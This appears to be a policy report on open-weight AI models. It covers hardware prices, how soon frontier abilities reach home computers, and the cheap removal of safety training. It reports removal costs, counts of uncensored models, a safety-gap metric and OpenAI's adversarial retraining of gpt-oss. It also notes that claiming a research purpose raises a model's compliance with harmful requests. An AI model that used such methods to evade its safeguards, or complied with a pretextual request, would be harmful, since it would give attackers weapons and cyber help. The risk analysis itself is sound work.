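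Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by several years. The most pessimistic is from SK Hynix, whose chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to last until at least 2030, as Roach (2026) reported in July in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. The company repeated the 2030 date in late October, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Samsung also expected 2027 to be worse than 2026, but expected the shortage to last through 2028, as Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung*, a July article for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

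Others expect the shortage to ease sooner. In September the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell forecast that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027 as capacity grew (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). In July some investors were already worried that record spending on data centres would end in too much memory, and this worry stalled a rally in memory companies' shares (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

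The manufacturers know their own building schedules, but they also benefit from predicting a long shortage, because customers who believe them will sign long contracts at high prices. Many customers are doing so. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that SK Hynix already has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Chen says Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year deals. These contracts are probably better evidence than the forecasts. Some of the customers presumably make consumer devices, but a company that sells small desktops to hobbyists will struggle to outbid a data-centre operator for the remaining capacity. Home buyers may well see little improvement before 2028, even if Sigmaintell is right about the market as a whole.

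### Ways around the retail price

A person who already owns a suitable machine pays nothing extra for hardware, even though prices have risen. Tens of millions of desktop graphics cards are sold in an ordinary year, mostly with 16 GB of memory or less. NVIDIA has sold cards with 24 GB or more to gamers since at least 2020, but it does not publish sales by model, so outsiders can only guess how many homes have one. Apple sold Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory in 2025, and a single one has enough memory for GLM 5.2, the model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, at 4 bits.

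Buyers can also choose used cards, whose average price has risen much more slowly than that of new cards. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) reports an average increase of 5.7% over six weeks to September, while new cards rose by 35% in three months. But two of the more powerful used models, the RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX, went up by 27% in those six weeks. The RX 7900 XTX has 24 GB, enough for a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with a conversation of perhaps 15,000 tokens. Buyers also take a risk with older cards. NVIDIA no longer makes the 24 GB RTX 4090, and Tom's Hardware warns that any RTX 40-series card still on sale has a good chance of being second-hand or having been used to mine cryptocurrency.

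The third way is to rent a machine from a cloud company by the hour, which avoids the purchase price. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for a card like the RTX 5090, a ten-hour job would cost $20, and the card's shop price of $6,599 would pay for about 3,300 hours, or four and a half months of continuous use. Rental companies buy their hardware in the same market as everyone else and will pass on some of the increase, but even at $10 an hour the job would cost $100. The rate would have to reach about $660 an hour before the job cost as much as a new card.

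Renting and owning hardware also work well together. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA at 16 bits is too big a job for any gaming card, but someone with a modest card can rent a large machine to do it, download the small file that results, and use it at home with a 4-bit copy of the model. The cloud company has a customer account and a payment record for those few hours, and it can refuse the job if it checks what its customers are doing, but it has no part in what happens afterwards.

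### Whether high prices restore control

High prices keep some people from running the largest models that fit on home hardware. Four linked DGX Sparks, which could hold GLM 5.2, cost about $16,000 at the launch price and about $28,000 at the October price. Many enthusiasts who would have paid $16,000 will not pay $28,000. A criminal group that expects to earn more than $28,000 probably will, and the difference hardly matters to a state.

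The barrier is much lower for a 120-billion-parameter model, since the $3,499.99 GMKtec machine has enough memory to run one, and it almost disappears for smaller models. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, takes up about 22 GB as a typical 4-bit file, so it fits in a PC with 32 GB of ordinary memory and without a dedicated graphics card. The machine has to read roughly 1.9 GB for each token, so memory that delivers 50 GB a second allows up to 26 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Long documents would be slow to process, but a model of this kind did well on García-Carrasco and colleagues' data-processing tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5 GB and runs on a $420 RTX 5050 or on many laptops.

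Memory prices would have to rise many times more than they did in 2026 before people couldn't afford the hardware to run models of this size, and by then they couldn't afford ordinary computers either.

High prices are also a poor substitute for a safeguard because legitimate users face the same prices as malicious ones. A doctor who wants to keep patients' notes private pays the same $6,599 as a fraudster, who can cover it with stolen money. High prices also hurt university researchers who need to run large models for safety research.

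Expensive hardware might help enforcement by leading some people to use a hosted model or rent a server instead of buying a machine, since the company providing the service can notice misuse and close the account. How much this helps depends on whether cloud companies look for misuse and on how many of the people who switch were dangerous. People planning crimes may be less likely to switch, because they have more reason than most to pay extra for a private machine.

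No government planned this barrier, and none can keep it in place. It exists because data centres are buying memory faster than three companies can make it. If Sigmaintell or the worried investors are right, it could begin to weaken in 2027 or 2028, when those companies start looking for customers other than data centres.

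## How soon frontier abilities reach a home computer

High memory prices limit the size of model people can run at home, but models of any given size keep improving. A gaming card can now run models that do what only the most capable models, called frontier models, could do about a year earlier. Capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a test score and an open-weight or home-sized model matching that score.

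People often confuse two lags. The open-weight lag is how far the best open-weight model of any size trails the best closed (hosted-only) model. The home lag is how far the best model that fits on one consumer graphics card trails it. News reports usually give the open-weight lag, which is a poor guide to home computers because the leading open-weight models are much too large for a consumer card. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the strongest of them, as of early December 2026, in the 3-trillion-parameter class. That is about 75 times the size that fits on a 32 GB card.

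### The home lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the main study of how long frontier abilities take to reach home computers in August 2025. It first worked out the largest model that would fit on the top gaming card of each period. For the RTX 5090, it allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical at 4 bits, plus 6.6 GB for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. This gave a limit of about 40 billion parameters. For the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, it set the limit at 28 billion.

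They then compared the best models under the limit with the best models overall on four measures. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests, including those two. LM Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer. For each measure, the researchers fitted one trend line to the small models and another to the frontier, then averaged the gap in time between the lines. The small models lagged by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the index and 12.4 on LM Arena, which Epoch AI summarised as 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI also wrote that the card cost under $2,500, but it now costs more.

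Three of the four measures overlap, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. In the fourth, LM Arena, people judge the answers, and there is no fixed list of questions to prepare for. Its longer lag fits Epoch AI's warning that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, and that the real lag may therefore be somewhat longer.

The estimate that an RTX 5090 can hold a model with 40 billion parameters also sets aside too little memory for long answers. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer, and by Epoch AI's figures the conversation would then take 15 GB. That leaves room for about 25 billion parameters. Compressing the cache that stores the conversation, or using some of the PC's ordinary memory, would recover part of the difference.

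There seems to be no newer version of the study, but a table Epoch AI published in May 2026 allows a rough check. It gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for the card. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3. The frontier therefore passed Qwen's level 10 to 12 months before Qwen reached it, at the slow end of the 2025 range.

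The best open-weight model of any size at that time, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2, a level OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed about six and a half months earlier. The need to fit on one card therefore added around four months to the lag. These lags are approximate because the uncertainty range for Qwen's score includes both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. A home user would also run Qwen at 4 bits, which might lower its score slightly.

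### Why estimates of the open-weight lag differ

Estimates made in 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from two to ten months, partly because they define catching up differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. On the same data, it rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed model.

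The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each open-weight model's lag from the first day a closed model had reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

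Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short. Their questions are on the internet, so developers can train on them or on very similar ones, deliberately or not. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from the models' developers, and a faulty setup on those servers can lower a model's score.

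Open-weight models also seem to trail closed ones in everyday work, as they do on the private tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in the paid industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

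The lag also depends on the ability. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when it came out. Yet it did badly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. British and American government testers used this benchmark for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

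The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed results on cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, tests models on 70 short tasks, from technical beginner to expert level, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On the ranges, the lag was nearly seven months. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges, and a model's failure there may reflect trouble sustaining long tasks more than a lack of hacking skill.

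In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag, using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Some of the underlying scores come from only a few tests. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in visual and spatial reasoning on a test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Ability tested | Source | Date | Open-weight lag |
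|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| General, public tests | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| General, private tests | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cyber | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
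| Visual and spatial | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The private tests and the cyber results are better guides to dangerous abilities than the general averages, and they suggest planning for an open-weight lag of roughly four to ten months. Nobody appears to have measured how long frontier cyber abilities take to reach home computers. If fitting a model on one graphics card adds four months for cyber ability too, that lag would be roughly eight to fourteen months.

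### What shortens the lag

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, on this collection. Imitating worked solutions takes much less computation than the trial and error that produced the teacher's ability.

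In Epoch AI's home-lag data, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of the model that it had trained on the outputs of its own much larger reasoning model, R1. That version scored 62%, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini had scored in September. It had as many parameters as the original, so anyone who could run the original could run the new version.

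DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a developer can also use a competitor's hosted model as the teacher. Cloutier and colleagues give this as one reason why no frontier company keeps its methods secret for long. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. One plausible reason is that a student model can't learn to write attack code from a hosted model that refuses to write it. If so, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight models.

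They did not slow it for long. In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the expensive initial stage. This doesn't rule out distillation, since post-training can use another model's outputs. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai has worked on this line of models since 2021 and is very good at it.

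Developers also train small models on far more data than they used to. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times as much as a 2022 study recommended for reaching a given standard with the least training compute. Training a small model for much longer takes more compute up front, but everyone who runs the model afterwards needs less memory.

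Better designs also help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has less than a fifth of R1's parameters, yet Osman considers it at least comparable at tool use, though he cites no matched test. He also cites research on 51 open models that found a trend called the densing law, in which the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months.

Hardware has contributed much less. The move from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch AI's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, which at that rate equals less than two months of progress in models. Osman gives the example of the RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020. It once ran Llama 2 and now runs Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, which he says surpass the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. People can therefore gain new abilities by downloading newer models, without replacing the card they own.

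### The warning period

The lag gives governments and companies some notice. When testers find a dangerous ability in a hosted model, they can expect an open-weight model to have it within months, and one small enough for a home computer some time after that. AISI calls this interval a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards.

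In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to selected defenders. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities, including GLM-5.3, had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers and governments distrust open-weight ones. But Epoch AI's independent scores largely support them. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5, both from April. The open-weight model had therefore nearly caught up in about four months.

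GLM-5.3 does not yet fit on a single graphics card. It shares a base model with GLM-5.2, so it is just as large, and most people who want to use it still depend on a cloud company or other host that can refuse them. They will no longer depend on one when a model of the same ability fits on a single card.

A home model that matches a hosted one on a test may also be less useful in practice, because it runs more slowly. AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt at a range. A home machine that wrote 100 tokens a second would take eleven and a half days to write that many. The attempt would take less time than that, since most of those tokens are probably text the model reads, but an attacker at home would still wait much longer than one with a rack of servers.

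The public may also have less notice than the lag suggests, because outsiders often learn of an ability late. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a company withholds a model for seven months and an open-weight model catches up four months after the release, the public gets four months' notice of an ability that has existed for eleven. Governments that test models before release gain part of those seven months as extra notice.

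### Whether the period is stable

The open-weight lag used to be longer. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. A competing open-weight model then followed o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in only about four months. It is unclear whether the lag has kept shrinking since then. AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since.

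Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed company makes an advance and pulls ahead, and the others then work out how it was done. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the catch-up time halves with each one. The two most recent eras fit this loosely. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, then 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the two closed models that opened the current era. The catch-up time therefore fell by 29% to 44%. Halving is a weak basis for prediction because there are only three eras, and the researchers chose the boundaries and benchmarks themselves. The choice of benchmarks matters a lot. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek's R1 matched the first reasoning model after 130 days, about half the 8.5 months that Cloutier and colleagues found.

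All of these figures also cover only gaps that open-weight models have already closed, and a closed model might make an advance that is much harder to copy. AISI raised this point in July, when it said that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The lag of about five months had broadly held through one of the biggest jumps on record.

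Company decisions could still change how long frontier abilities take to reach home computers. The lag would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, or if closed companies found a way to prevent distillation. It could shrink if closed companies sold the right to train on their models' outputs. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the leading closed companies sell this right to American open-weight developers, so that safer American models can compete with Chinese ones, but the sales would also give everyone else less time to prepare.

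### Forecasts for home machines

Osman predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, and calls this conservative. He heads Osmantic, which helps people and businesses run AI on their own hardware, so he benefits if customers believe that a card they buy today will run better models over time. The densing law gives a similar date. Going from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months. Counting from GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, that would be September 2027.

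Epoch AI's home lag implies an earlier date. Cloutier and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 had passed GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. With a home lag of 10 to 12 months, a model as good as GPT-5.2 should fit on one card by about the end of 2026, roughly a year before Osman expects it, even though he sells local AI. The most likely reason for the difference is that small models do better on benchmarks than on the long practical tasks Osman cares about.

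His record is hard to check. He says he predicted in December that a model equal in quality to Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of memory, and that this happened by March 2026, but he names no test. On Epoch AI's index, even Kimi K2.5, which is far too large for that card, scored slightly below Opus 4.5.

The same two methods give a range of dates for when the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview could reach a home computer. Adding 10 to 12 months to April 2026 gives February to April 2027. Applying the densing law to GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview, gives November 2027. The later date seems more likely, because the earlier estimate relies on a lag measured with general benchmarks, and open-weight models have tended to be further behind on cyber tasks.

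Abilities that depend on a large store of knowledge may take longer still. Osman reports that Qwen 3.6-27B beats Qwen 3.5-397B, which is nearly 15 times its size and only two or three months older. Alibaba's own results support this for some coding tests, but the larger model scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. A small model has less room to store facts, and distillation does not change that. A biologist's specialised knowledge might therefore reach home machines later than a programmer's skill, although users can make up part of the difference by supplying documents.

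## How quickly safety training can be removed, and what that unlocks

Models that people download to their home computers usually come with the developer's refusal training. The owner of the computer can remove that training in minutes for tens of dollars, or download a copy from which someone else has already removed it. How dangerous the modified model is depends on whether it has enough knowledge to give good answers to the requests it used to refuse.

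### The falling cost of removal

Volkov found in *Badllama 3* (2024) that removing safety training took hundreds of hours on a graphics chip in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The computing needed to remove it from a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $200 in 2023, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

Casper and colleagues estimate in their 2026 review that removing a model's safety training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. This estimate is for models that can withstand thousands of steps of retraining, so removing ordinary refusal training should cost less. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the research group Alice removed a model's safety training in under ten minutes on a standard laptop, according to the law firm Akerman.

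Removing the safeguards from very large models costs more, but not enough to deter anyone who can afford to run them. According to a summary titled *Automated draft from LLL*, independent evaluators of Kimi K2.5, which is far too big for a gaming card, cut its refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release. It also noted in July 2026 that nobody outside Moonshot AI could say whether the safeguards on the much larger Kimi K3 could be removed the same way.

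Even $500 is much less than a top gaming card costs, so the price of hardware does not protect the safeguards of a model that fits on a machine someone already owns.

### Why removal is cheap

Refusal training changes a model much less than the training before it. During initial training on trillions of tokens, a model learns most of what it knows, including chemistry, biology and programming that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Refusal training uses far fewer examples and leaves that knowledge in the weights. Someone who wants to reverse it therefore only has to change how the model responds, which is the kind of simple adjustment that LoRA can make with little compute.

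Removing the knowledge itself is harder. Casper and colleagues point out that once a model has learned something, that knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change. A developer would have to erase the dangerous parts of the model's biology knowledge without damaging the related useful parts.

If this explanation is right, an altered model should do about as well as the original on tests of knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) checked this on two families of models and found that removing the safeguards did not significantly affect accuracy.

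### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data degraded a model's safety training.

Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its customer-service conversations. None of the conversations contains a dangerous request, so nothing in the training rewards the model for refusing one. Training it to handle complaints better can disturb the weights that refusal depends on. The company may never notice, because the model does its job well and customers rarely ask about weapons. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that if the company then publishes the model or offers it as an online service, malicious users can exploit its weakened safeguards.

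Accidents of this kind make it harder to write a rule against removing safeguards. A rule that ignored intent would penalize businesses that meant no harm, while a rule that required intent would let deliberate offenders claim they had made a mistake. A cloud company that screened its customers' training data for harmful examples would find none in the customer-service conversations. Businesses can at least protect themselves by retesting the model's refusals after fine-tuning.

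### How many altered models are in circulation

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) gives the most detailed count of altered models. It found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. Most of the other entries were compressed copies of these models, which run more easily on home machines. Merged models and collections of harmful training data made up the rest of the 12,360 repositories counted.

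Before November 2025, people published about 89 new altered models a month, and making them required some understanding of how language models work internally. Then a program that automates the process came out, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on many laptops, made up 41% of all entries.

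These figures are approximate. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the repositories and did not check the results against human judgement. It also searched for models only on Hugging Face, so it missed copies on other platforms and copies held privately.

Earlier counts used different definitions. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from December 2025, put the number at about 7,000 using a simple keyword search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, and the number of new ones each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. However, the most downloaded model on its list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release from the French company Mistral, so the study seems to have counted some models that never had safeguards to remove. There are clearly thousands of deliberately altered models, but a more precise figure depends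 on whether copies are counted.

The number of altered models is a poor measure of criminal use, because people also want models that refuse less for writing fiction, adult role-play or testing their own computer security. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used altered models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all the applications.

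### The safety gap

To find out how much danger the safeguards had been holding back, Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They tested Llama 3 models from Meta with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 72 billion. For each version of a model they calculated:

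effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions in a field such as biology that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless but test knowledge that someone building a weapon would need. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers multiplied the two because a model is of little use to an attacker unless it both complies with dangerous requests and gets the answers right.

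On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both Llama models, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The increase, called the safety gap, would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. The real compliance rates varied, but the gap widened with model size in both families.

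The formula probably understates how much size matters. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one, the smallest model scores 0.40 and the largest 0.80. By that measure, removing the largest model's safeguards unlocks twice as much knowledge as removing the smallest model's.

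With their safeguards in place, all the Llama models scored below 0.05 except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied with more dangerous requests than the others. A developer who tested only these original versions would have concluded that the 405-billion-parameter model was about as safe as the 1-billion-parameter model.

Removing safety training can make a model perform worse. One of the researchers' two methods made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models, while the other left their quality almost unchanged. The Combating Terrorism Center also reports that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals, particularly at the largest sizes. A user who picks an altered model at random may get one that is worse than the original, although someone who compares a few can probably avoid this.

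Other tests also found high compliance. In the Combating Terrorism Center's tests, two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. A 2025 survey that 10a Labs cites found that altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average.

The study covers only two families of models, both with fairly ordinary safeguards. It also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones in the same field. If altered models make more mistakes when someone asks for real help with a weapon, the true gap is smaller.

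The largest Llama model has never fit on a gaming card, but the small Qwen models that Osman ranks above it do. His comparison may not extend to specialised biology. Even so, a gap that widens as models become more capable will widen on the same home computer as its owner downloads better models.

### Teaching a model new dangerous skills

Removing refusals gives a user access to what a model can already do. Making it more capable of something dangerous is a separate and much more expensive job. OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a skilled attacker could achieve.

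"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a seven-figure computing budget. That is at least ten thousand times the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues give as the cost of removing safeguards. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could retrain gpt-oss extensively.

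The researchers removed nearly all of the model's refusals without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained it further in each field and compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.

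In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was very good at answering written questions. On a test about planning and producing a biological threat, it did better than the human experts, while the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a skill needed to make experiments work.

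Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser. Removing refusals is cheap, and anyone running a model at home can connect it to the web, although OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to search more effectively. The million-dollar budget therefore overstates what an attacker would need to spend to get most of the added dangerous capability.

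The cyber training raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, got through any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on approaches that might have worked. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own copy of some software, but probably not on a live system where someone might notice.

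These results helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. The company rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and it had already judged o3 to be below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the hostile retraining. The company also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

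The study is unusually informative, even though OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported this kind of test before release. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's potential, since their training material was limited and the tools they gave it were simple. On the other hand, the comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and they were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested.

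### Whether an altered model adds much

OpenAI's comparison with other models was an estimate of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could do without it. Tse and colleagues consider this added risk minimal when a model only duplicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to find. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor open-weight models and act if their abilities grew.

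According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tried to test the old argument that dangerous information is on the web anyway. It put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 25 of which still had their safeguards. It then ran equivalent web searches and compared the models' answers with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material, and nine of them gave accurate, practical instructions.

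Giving one such answer is a low bar when each model answered about 90 questions, and having instructions is far from having a working weapon. But the result counts against the claim that a model offers nothing beyond a search engine. According to the article, a model can also help over a long conversation by correcting mistakes, settling doubts and encouraging the user.

The same test supports a different objection, that an altered model offers little more help than an unaltered one. When the testers said their purpose was research rather than something openly harmful, compliance with the same technical request rose from 17% to 42%. Someone who lies about their purpose can therefore get a good deal of help without removing a model's safety training. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, involving at least 11 tools. The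 article does not report how many of those tools were altered open-weight models.

However, someone who lies to a hosted model leaves a record, and the provider can close the account. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers also added safeguards in 2025, such as filters on questions and answers, to stop their new models from helping with weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. An altered open-weight model of the same ability would have none of these protections. As hosted models become harder to misuse, such a model adds more risk, even if its own abilities stay the same.

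Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. In a talk, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which explains that offenders prefer these generators because they work offline on the offender's own device, where there is little opportunity to moderate or detect the content. Other tools with similar abilities are a poor substitute if using them is likely to get the offender caught.

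Marginal risk is also a poor measure of how danger builds up over many releases. If a government allowed any open-weight model that scored no more than three points above the best one already available, ten releases could raise the top score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one biology test, and other open-weight models did about as well. The marginal risk was small, but the best models were all within five points of human experts.

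A comparison made on release day also goes out of date. Better tools for searching the web or running a model as an agent can make the same weights more useful to an attacker years later, when it is too late to withdraw them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the comparison when circumstances change.

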